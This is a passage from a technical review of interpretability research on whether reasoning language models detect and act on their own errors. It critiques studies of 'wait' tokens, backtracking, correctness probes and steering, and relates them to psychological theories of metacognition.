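Identical directions would score 1, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would score close to 0. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have linked a new behaviour to something the base model already represented.

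It is unclear what the base model's vector represents. The vector does not directly promote "wait" or "but", so its effect must depend on processing in later layers. It is active through much of a normal trace, including places where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several cues the model combines. They did not test whether it is stronger after mistakes, so it may have little to do with correctness.

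Their measure of backtracking also counts words, which becomes less reliable under steering. GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences containing the keyword were backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest steering strength they checked. Random noise in the hidden states also made "Wait" more common. Part of the steering effect may therefore be extra uses of the word without any backtracking.

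### Whether "Wait" is a habit

A model could write "Wait" because the word is common in its training traces, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Where the model wrote "wait", it had given the word an average probability of 0.88. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into traces that had none, the probability of another rose about 100-fold over the next 20 tokens. When they suppressed eight such words, including "but" and "however", accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test set barely changed, while responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

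The 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ding and colleagues measured it only where the model had written "wait", and only in the 100 responses that used the word most. Suppose the probability is 0.9 at half of all possible positions and 0.1 at the other half. The average is 0.5, but most of the written "waits" come from the first half, so the average among those is

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.82.$$

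A model that had just detected an error would also give "wait" a high probability. To distinguish error detection from habit, researchers would have to compare the word's probability after right and wrong steps. The insertion result is better evidence of habit, since the added word carried no information about a mistake. But the starting probability matters, because a 100-fold rise from one in 100,000 is still only one in 1,000.

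In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) decomposed the hidden states of R1-Distill-Llama-8B into 32,768 features and selected the 50 that most promote "wait" and the 50 that most suppress it. Strengthening many of the promoting features only produced strings of "wait wait wait". Steering with some of the suppressing features made the model return to its first approach or express uncertainty. A few other features brought the reasoning trace to a conclusion when steered in one direction and prolonged it when steered in the other. Most of these observations come from a single prompt.

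Models also use "wait" in more than one way. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes "waits" that come before the probability of the answer jumps, while the model is still exploring, from later ones that introduce a check of an answer it has already reached. Many of the later ones could be habit, even if the earlier ones respond to real difficulties.

### Backtracking after planted errors

If backtracking responds to errors, inserting an error should trigger it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) started models' reasoning traces with a mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the models continue. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder MATH problems. Three models distilled from R1 did so in fewer than 6% of cases on the grade-school problems. The strongest evidence that backtracking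 is a habit also comes from an R1-distilled model. Models trained on R1's traces may learn to produce the backtracking word more readily than they learn when to use it, but the paper compared too few models to establish this.

In 55 to 78% of the grade-school cases, the distilled models still wrote the right answer after a trace that ended with a wrong result. In one example, the trace ended with \$20 and the final answer was \$18. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but the model may instead have solved the easy problem again while writing its answer. Recovery persisted when they hid the question, which rules out solving it from the question, but the model could still have redone the sum from the numbers in the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats such silent bypassing of an error as separate from correcting it.

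The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. Without planted errors, R1-8B's reasoning trace reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the grade-school problems. The model still gave the right final answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all the problems. Planted slips in simple arithmetic may be much easier to repair than mistakes a model makes by itself.

### Changing answers without text

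Some models reason without writing anything, so verbal habits can't explain any backtracking they show. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its hidden states through the same four layers many times before it produces a word. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read its current answer after each one. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) tracked these answers over 30 passes on 260 four-option questions.

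A backtrack here means that one answer led for at least three passes, then a different one led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when the model was asked what starfish are, its leading answer was first "fish" and then "echinoderm". Backtracks occurred in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new answer was right 52% of the time. Cases with a backtrack had 34% higher accuracy than those without.

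This looks like backtracking aimed at errors, although the 25% chance rate that Cui and Ye compare with the 72% is too low. It assumes four options, but their three categories of abandoned answer are all wrong options and add up to 100%, so 33% is a better comparison. Switches away from a right answer therefore either never happened or are missing from the table. If every switch started from a wrong answer, a random choice among the other three options would have been right 33% of the time. The 52% is a clear improvement on that, though nearly half of the switches still led to another wrong answer.

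The model may switch answers without having detected a mistake. Early passes may give a rough guess based on word associations, which later passes refine. The accuracy comparison is also between different questions, and the model may switch more often on those it can eventually answer. The result does show that a network can revise its leading answer without writing the word "Wait". *Reasoning Theater* gives mixed evidence on whether text-based models also do this between the words they write.

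### How often a recheck changes the answer

Rechecks of a finished answer rarely change it. *First Try Matters* covers 3,427 traces from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The steps after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Usually, less than 2% of the rechecks changed a wrong answer to a right one.

Models may find more mistakes when they check intermediate steps. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the reflective steps in mathematics traces. Between 85 and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, so up to 15% may have corrected something.

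Training on traces with many rechecks makes models more accurate, mainly by improving their first answers. *First Try Matters* trained two chat models on traces cut off after either the first or the sixth statement of an answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The longer traces raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Training data can therefore make models more accurate and teach them to recheck without teaching them to correct themselves.

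Most first answers may already be right, so a low rate of change does not by itself show that the checks are useless. It is more informative to measure the share of wrong answers that a model corrects and the share of right answers that it spoils. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, at many stages of its training, attempt mathematics problems 320,000 times and then try again after a cue to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong.

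The researchers conclude that this is more than random flipping. Accuracy did improve, but mostly because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. It corrected 23.3% of the wrong answers and changed 22.8% of the right ones to wrong, so it hardly distinguished between them. At those rates, a second attempt helps only if the first answer has less than about a 51% chance of being right.

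Spontaneous changes of strategy were rarer, occurring in 2.6% of the same model's mathematics traces. Of those traces, 14.4% reached a correct answer, compared with 32.7% of the rest. After controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature, the gap was about 8 percentage points. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro interpret these changes as a symptom of unstable reasoning. But the same pattern would appear if the model changed strategy only when its current approach was failing, and often failed to recover.

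Newer models are more selective, at least on some tasks. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, which use pictures and the arrangement of characters to represent words. It compared each model's first and last answers wherever both appeared in the visible reasoning.

| Model | First answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net gain (points) |
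|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 2.3 |

All eleven models were more accurate in their last answers than in their first. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected wrong answers about four times as often as it changed right ones to wrong, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did both at the same rate. Some of the rates are based on few cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed only about 100 characters of reasoning per puzzle and rarely started with a right answer that it could then change.

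### Noticing an error and repairing it

A failed recheck can mean that the model missed the error, or that it noticed the error but couldn't fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failures in four chat models mainly to missing the error. Inserted expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths. The models also had difficulty with repair, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

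*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports similar evidence for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ's fixed none and made three right answers wrong. The models were then prompted to explain what had gone wrong in 62 answers they had failed to correct and to consider alternatives, and they fixed 43. But the prompt implied that the answers were wrong, and it wasn't tested on right answers, so the result doesn't show how many of those it would have spoiled.

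On the rebus puzzles, 33 to 67% of the traces that explicitly identified a conflict, depending on the model, contained no effective revision afterwards. The earlier reasoning seems to be part of what prevents revision. Guo and colleagues took points where two Qwen models held a wrong answer, removed the earlier reasoning and kept the puzzle and a standard summary of the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max then kept its wrong answer in 9% of cases instead of 48%, but it usually switched to another wrong answer, and the share it corrected rose only from 11% to 16%.

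## Whether changing the signal makes the reasoning more accurate

A correctness signal could help a model control its effort, so that it rechecks doubtful answers and stops at good ones, or help it repair errors by pushing the reasoning towards the right answer. In the first case, the signal could make the model try again after a wrong answer without containing any information about the right one.

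Yuan et al. and Nwadike et al. both built probes that accurately predict whether an answer is correct, but found that steering with this signal did not reliably make models more accurate. Yuan et al. conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". However, both studies mainly test whether steering can fix wrong answers, so they leave open whether the signal controls how much effort the model puts into reasoning.

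### A probe for errors that the text does not show

Yuan and colleagues tested eight ordinary chat models and one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote numbered solutions to 100 problems from the 500-problem MATH test set, and the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token. In cross-validation, with a fifth of the problems held back each time, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. They tested five of the models on 200 further problems, where it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The headline figure of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B, and the figure for the reasoning model is 0.85.

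Some of the labels look doubtful. The 72-billion-parameter model had the highest probe score but solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 62%, a gap that mathematical ability is unlikely to explain. The researchers limited outputs to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so many of the solutions labeled wrong may have been unfinished, and a probe at the last token could easily detect that. The limit is especially tight for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose outputs averaged about 3,400 tokens in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

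The study's evidence for hidden awareness comes from two comparisons with what the models wrote. First, the models stated nearly the same confidence for wrong and right solutions, and for 65% of wrong solutions they stated a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 while the probe score indicated an error. Second, a classifier trained on the word frequencies in the first step of each solution predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the hidden state at the same point.

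The researchers call this difference of 0.20 a concealment gap. But the hidden state also carries information about the question, which the text classifier was not given. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a gap of the same size between predictions from hidden states and predictions from the question's words, before any reasoning began. A model that encodes the question's difficulty would produce such a gap even if it concealed nothing.

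The paper also overstates how early the signal appears. It describes the first step as capturing 98% of the full solution's performance, but this compares the first step's score of 0.787 with a full-solution score of 0.800 on only 89 solutions. The headline score is 0.953, and the first step provides about 63% of that score's improvement over the chance level of 0.5.

### The comparison within one problem

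To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. They measured the difference in probe scores with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

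where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table applies this conversion.

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Cohen's $d$ | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the score falls from 0.95 most of the way to chance when the problem is held fixed. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for $d$ and calls the differences significant, but its table includes a value of 0.13 and none above 0.69.

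In the reasoning model, correct solutions scored as slightly more error-prone than incorrect ones, the opposite of the expected direction. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.447$), and 14 problems are too few to show that the signal is absent. But the study provides no evidence that a reasoning model's hidden states distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

### Four attempts to use the signal

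The researchers then tried to improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their first method was to change the hidden states during generation:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one and pointing towards "wrong". Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary ablation.

The smaller model's accuracy was 53% without steering, 55 to 56% with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 5, and 47% with $\alpha = 8$. The larger model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% with $\alpha = 8$. Even on 200 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these results are consistent with either no effect or a modest gain.

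The formula is also a poor way to push a model towards correctness. When $\alpha$ is above 1, it reverses a state's position along the direction, so it moves states from the "right" side to the "wrong" side as well as from "wrong" to "right". With $\alpha = 8$, for example, a state at 3, on the "wrong" side, moves to −21, and a state at −3, on the "right" side, moves to 21.

The second method left generation alone and used the probe to choose among several finished solutions. With 12 solutions per problem, the results were:

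| How the answer is chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

Averaged over both models and all three sample sizes, the probe beat random choice by about 1.5 points. A probe for problem difficulty would also reach a high AUROC across problems, here 0.95, but choose nearly at random among answers to the same problem. Comparing answers to the same problem suggests that this probe detects slightly more than difficulty, but not enough to be useful.

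Other probes have done better at selection. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) gained 5.3 points on medical exam questions by using a probe to choose among ten answers, while majority voting gained 7.4. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports nearly equal results on trivia questions for a probe (77.8%) and a majority vote (77.1%), although perfect selection would have scored 87.9%. Yuan and colleagues' failure may therefore be due more to their probe than to hidden states in general.

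For the third method, the researchers asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three points in both models. Revising only the wrong solutions, which required the answer key, raised it by one point. Since 40% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were wrong, it corrected only about one wrong answer in 40. When it revised everything, it must also have changed about one right answer in 15 to a wrong one. Even a perfect correctness signal could have raised accuracy by only one point here, because the model rarely corrected its errors when asked to.

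In the last method, patching, the researchers blended hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at a problem that the model sometimes solved. An equal mixture reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero and the larger model's from 33% to 7%. They regard this as the strongest evidence that the signal is not causal. But a blend of two solutions' states may match neither solution, and replacing the states completely did less damage, leaving accuracy at 35% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Patching also changes everything else that a state encodes, such as the current step and the numbers in use.

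In the patching experiments, subtracting part of the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, a gain that the paper's summary leaves out. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case correct answers would have risen from five to seven. That sample is too small to establish a benefit or rule one out.

### ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training a model small enough to examine in detail. Their task, ChainSearch, extends Countdown, the number game that Lee and colleagues used. A player receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move replaces two of the numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient, which must be a positive whole number. The player may leave some numbers unused. The word BACK marks a return to an earlier set of numbers. For a target of 425, a trace might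 run:

> Start with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75.
>
> 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50, 450.
>
> BACK to 3, 6, 10, 10, 50, 75.
>
> 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75, 500.
>
> 500 − 75 = 425. The answer is (10 × 50) − 75.

The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters from scratch, first on almost 7 million traces of random exploration and then on about 800,000 solutions produced by a search algorithm. The model solved 71% of the test problems, which left enough failures to study.

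They used two labels, reachability and final-answer correctness. Reachability is whether the current numbers can still make the target without going back, and final-answer correctness is whether the whole trace ends in a right expression. Suppose the target is 425, and the model has made 450 and then adds 10, 10 and 50. The remaining numbers, 3, 70 and 450, cannot make 425, so the target is unreachable, though a BACK could make it reachable again. Unlike difficulty, reachability can change with every move, so it is a better label for whether the reasoning is on track.

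The paper's example of a dead end is wrong. It says 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 cannot make 425, but 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The error may affect only the illustration, since the paper describes the experimental labels as exact.

### Three ways to build a direction

A probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups of hidden states, so they need not be the best direction for steering. Nwadike and colleagues therefore built directions in three ways:

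- They trained a linear probe and used its weights.
- They took the difference in means between correct and incorrect cases, as Cheng and colleagues did for confidence.
- They kept the model fixed and adjusted an added vector to make a correct final expression as probable as possible, which they call direct optimisation.

They used the first two methods with both labels and direct optimisation only with final-answer correctness.

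Probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance from early in the trace, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The high late score is unsurprising because the text usually shows by then whether the search has reached the target. The directions for the two labels were only partly aligned. Alignment was clearest at the attention heads, where the cosine similarity between the mean-difference directions was about 0.5.

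The researchers then steered the model and compared its final answers with those it gave without steering. The table shows three of the results for attention heads, each on 256 problems.

| Direction | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At its usual accuracy, the model would get about 74 of 256 problems wrong, so the five improved answers are about 7% of its errors. Four other answers got worse, so the net gain is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{5+4}/256$, or 1.2 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a gain of one or two points would be hard to detect.

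Steering other parts of the network gave similarly mixed results, and steering more often mainly made more answers worse. The researchers tried 236 settings, so the failure is not due to one unlucky choice of layer or token. But they compared steering strengths on only 16 validation problems per setting, about five of which the model would normally fail, so they could easily have missed the best strength.

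A vector optimised directly for correct answers has to work for every problem, so it cannot contain the expression that a particular problem needs. This limits what otherwise looks like the fairest test. When the model's search had failed, the vector was trained towards an expression the search had never found. A vector might make the model search more carefully, but this one was trained only on the final expression, after the search was over.

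The model's training also did little to teach it to act on reachability. In one example trace, with a target of 202, the search makes 8 × 25 = 200 while a 2 is still available. It then goes back, tries two other products, returns to 200 and adds the 2. A model that imitates such traces learns to abandon promising states. The results from this 3-million-parameter model may not apply to a large model trained by reinforcement learning, which might make more use of the same signal.

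### Tests of effort and tests of repair

A signal can be called "causal" if it affects how much effort a model puts into reasoning or whether the model repairs its errors. A signal that determined whether a model wrote "Wait" would be causal, but it could still fail all four of Yuan and colleagues' tests.

| Intervention | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering confidence (Cheng and colleagues) | Effort | Backtracking and trace length changed |
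| Switching off verification heads (Lee and colleagues) | Effort | The model rejected right solutions and kept searching |
| Removing the error direction (Yuan and colleagues) | Repair | No clear gain |
| Asking for revisions (Yuan and colleagues) | Repair | The models hardly ever repaired an error |
| Patching from right solutions (Yuan and colleagues) | Repair | Accuracy usually fell |
| Steering towards correctness (Nwadike and colleagues) | Repair | About as many answers worsened as improved |

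Using a probe's scores to choose among finished solutions tests whether the probe can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. It doesn't test whether the signal affects how much the model reasons or whether it corrects its errors, because the model never receives the scores.

Yuan and colleagues' results support the narrow claim that their probe's direction offers no easy way to correct the answers of two small chat models. They did not measure whether steering changed how often a model rechecked its work. Nwadike and colleagues conclude more carefully that a direction can predict correctness without being useful for improving it. They found that steering changed the length of traces and the use of BACK, but the changes followed no common pattern across methods and positions. These results leave open whether the signal controls backtracking.

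A failed intervention is more informative when the same method has been shown to work on something else. Han and colleagues tested their steering method this way, and it changed none of the 400 answers it should have changed. Yuan and colleagues report no comparable test.

Liu tried 29 set-ups for steering Llama-3.1-8B away from a common type of error. None reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 medical questions, although the same code did change how often the model refused requests. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The model therefore seems to use something that lies along the error direction, and Liu suggests that this direction overlaps with computations the model needs for right answers.

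### Steering that does raise accuracy

Better directions may succeed where these failed. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that ordinary probes depend heavily on the question. Probes that read hidden states 15% of the way through a solution had an average AUROC on MATH of 0.66 across questions but 0.51 within a question. They then trained new directions on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, matched by how far each attempt had progressed.

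Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with these directions raised its accuracy from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 problems from each dataset, in which steering corrected 23 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong in total. Chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance, but the paper does not compare the effect with that of steering with random vectors.

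Steering worked best near the start of a solution, where the directions were generally worst at distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones. Near the end, where they distinguished them best, steering corrected almost no mathematics answers. He et al. explain that an early change can affect more of the remaining reasoning. This fits the idea that a late correctness signal reflects how the work has gone but has little effect on the result.

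A vector can also raise accuracy without representing correctness. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained by reinforcement learning can match the mathematics scores of fully retrained models. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that such a vector in the last layer acted mainly on the first word of the response, making "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting a solution more methodically may be enough to improve it.

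Another approach is to intervene only when the model's reasoning seems to be going wrong. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) monitored selected attention heads for patterns that distinguish wrong attempts from right ones at the same problem. When a head's output moved too far in the directions associated with wrong attempts, they removed part of that movement and left the rest of the output unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test set rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, compared with 49.8% when they steered constantly along a probe's direction. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 86.0% of problems, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

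In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) steered the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards or away from those that normally come just before a final answer. This made solutions shorter or longer, but changed accuracy on GSM8K by only about one percentage point at moderate strengths. To repair faulty reasoning, they also pulled hidden states back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever the states strayed too far from it. This raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps, but made almost no difference on problems with five or fewer.

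They also used a correctness probe to decide when to insert an extra reasoning step before the final answer. Inserting the step every time lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, but inserting it only when the probe predicted an error (12% of cases) raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Of the 1,319 test answers, the probe flagged about 162, of which 90 were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of the wrong answers (29%) and made 14 of the roughly 72 right ones wrong (19%).

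At those rates, an extra step helps only if the current answer has less than about a 60% chance of being right, since $0.29/(0.29+0.19) \approx 0.60$. About 44% of the flagged answers were right, so the extra step was worthwhile for them, but it did more harm than good on the unflagged answers. The probe supplied no corrections and raised accuracy only by directing the extra step to answers that were likely to need it.

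## Whether acting on the signal counts as monitoring one's own reasoning

Sun and colleagues used a probe to choose which answers should get an extra reasoning step. The probe evaluated the answers, and a rule outside the model acted on the results. A reasoning model that backtracks because an internal signal indicates that its answer is doubtful would do both itself. Psychologists call these two functions monitoring and control, and an accurate probe is not enough to show that a model meets their definitions.

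### Two levels of a thinking system

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide a thinking system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates that model. In control, information flows the other way and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action.

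Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that issues commands without feedback. A probe run on finished traces is spylike because it cannot affect the reasoning it measures.

They describe a decision about when to stop studying that closely resembles the decision about when to end a trace. A learner sets a standard of mastery, judges how well they know an item, and stops when the judgement reaches the standard. The judgement can determine when the learner stops even if it is badly wrong. In one experiment, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they later recalled only 49% of the items. A reasoning model therefore wouldn't need well-calibrated confidence to count as monitoring itself.

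Nelson and Narens also count predictions as monitoring, such as a sense of how hard an item will be to learn. By that standard, a hidden state that encodes a problem's difficulty could support a kind of monitoring if the model used that information, perhaps to plan a longer trace.

### Where confidence comes from

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of confidence. Suppose a person must judge whether some dots are moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). They receive a noisy sample $X_{\text{act}}$ drawn from a bell curve centred on $d$, and choose "right" if the sample is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct.

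In the first-order model, confidence comes from the same sample as the choice. If both directions are equally likely and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of rightward motion is

$$P(d=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

A sample of −0.2 leads to the choice "left" with a confidence of 0.60. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other direction would have changed the choice. A purely first-order system therefore can't conclude that it has just made a mistake.

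In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice. If the next sample is 1.0, the two samples add up to 0.8 and the probability of rightward motion rises to 0.83. Confidence in "left" therefore falls to 0.17, and the person has detected an error.

In the second-order model, confidence draws on a separate sample $X_{\text{conf}}$, which may be correlated with the first. The person combines it with the choice $a$ that they have just made:

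$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}})\,P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d).$$

Suppose the separate sample is 1.0 and uncorrelated with the first. That sample alone implies a 0.12 probability of leftward motion. But the person also knows that their choices are right 84% of the time, so having chosen "left" is evidence for "left". Combining the two pieces of evidence gives a confidence of 0.42 in "left".

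| Model | What confidence draws on | Confidence in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The sample behind the choice (−0.2) | 0.60 |
| Postdecisional | That sample and a later one (1.0) | 0.17 |
| Second-order | A separate sample (1.0) and the choice itself | 0.42 |

As the correlation between the two samples rises, the confidence sample tends to contain the same mistakes as the sample used to make the choice, so the person misses more errors. If the samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one.

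The second-order model also predicts that people judge their own performance more accurately after they act than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that fit this prediction. People's confidence distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones more efficiently when they had information about their own response.

For a language model, the natural first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues found that this signal could not explain which of Gemma's wrong answers it rejected. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted Gemma's verdict at about chance (AUROC 0.48), while its stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.74. In their study of how models compute stated confidence, they steered the hidden state from which Gemma produces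 the first token of its answer, and this had no effect on the confidence it later stated.

The paper concludes that Gemma has a second-order system. Its results rule out the simplest first-order model, but a postdecisional system can also detect errors by continuing to process after it answers, and Gemma can do this in the layers and tokens that follow an answer. To support the second-order model specifically, the evidence would have to show that Gemma's own choice influences its confidence.

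The first-order account was never very plausible for reasoning models. They usually sample their tokens, so an intermediate answer may not be the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Every later check also adds evidence about that answer, so a reasoning trace works, by design, much like the postdecisional model.

### The argument that reasoning models monitor themselves

The claim needs three premises:

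1. When a reasoning model states an intermediate answer, one of its internal states carries information about whether that answer is right.
2. Later processing uses this state, because of what it indicates about the answer, to determine whether the model rechecks, revises or stops.
3. The information concerns the model's own reasoning and not only the problem or the truth of a statement.

A model that met all three conditions would be monitoring and controlling its reasoning in Nelson and Narens's sense. Monitoring alone would only require another part of the network to receive the information, not to act on it.

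### Information about the answer itself

Zhang and colleagues' probes show that hidden states predict correctness, but much of that success could come from the difficulty of the problem. Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection study of Gemma provides better evidence of information about a particular answer. They estimated how reliably Gemma could answer each question by sampling 20 responses to it. A probe for Gemma's verdict on its answer still improved predictions of whether it would change that answer, raising the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, after they had accounted for this estimate and Gemma's stated confidence, verdict and token probabilities.

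A task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also removes clues in the answer's wording. An ant follows moves on a grid, and a candidate answer gives its final position. The wrong candidates are right answers to other problems, so a classifier that sees only the candidate scores exactly 0.500. On short paths, a hidden-state probe reached 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output reached 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the two scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54. The hidden states encoded whether the candidate was correct only where the model could partly work out the answer.

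This modestly supports the first premise. It isn't evidence about whether the information concerns the model's own reasoning, because the researchers supplied the candidates.

### Using the signal for what it indicates

Gemma also shows that information can be present at several positions but matter at only some of them. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer, restoring the hidden state at the line break after the answer brought back most of Gemma's ability to detect errors. A probe could also read the coming verdict at the next token and at a later position, but restoring the hidden state at either one brought back none of this ability.

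In reasoning models, Cheng and colleagues changed backtracking by steering confidence, and Lee and colleagues switched off a few attention heads in a small model, which stopped it from accepting correct solutions. Nwadike and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tried to improve accuracy and failed, but their results are weaker evidence here because they mainly tested whether models could repair errors.

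The harder requirement is that the model uses the signal because it indicates whether the answer is correct. A direction for doubt might instead make "But" more likely only because the word often follows doubtful sentences. One sign that the model meets the requirement is that it behaves differently at the same level of confidence when the consequences of a mistake change.

Kumaran and colleagues tested something close to this in their abstention study. They first modelled the choice to abstain as

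$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty}).$$

The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which its probability of abstaining is one half. For example, with an intercept of $\beta_0 = 4$, a confidence coefficient of $\beta_C = -10$ and no effect of difficulty, the threshold is 0.4. In the last phase, models were told to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and their abstentions shifted as that threshold was varied.

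A fixed reflex would not adjust in this way. But the prompt told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it and compare the rating with the threshold, so the instruction linked confidence to action. Models get no such instruction when they produce an ordinary reasoning trace. Researchers could run a similar test on traces by stating in the problem how serious a wrong answer would be, then measuring whether the model stops reasoning at a different level of confidence.

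Training history gives another way to understand the requirement. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. If backtracking after doubtful answers earned more reward, training would have strengthened the link between the signal and backtracking because the signal tracks mistakes. A model that learned by imitating another model's traces might write "Wait" in many of the same places without that link.

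### Whether the signal concerns the model's own reasoning

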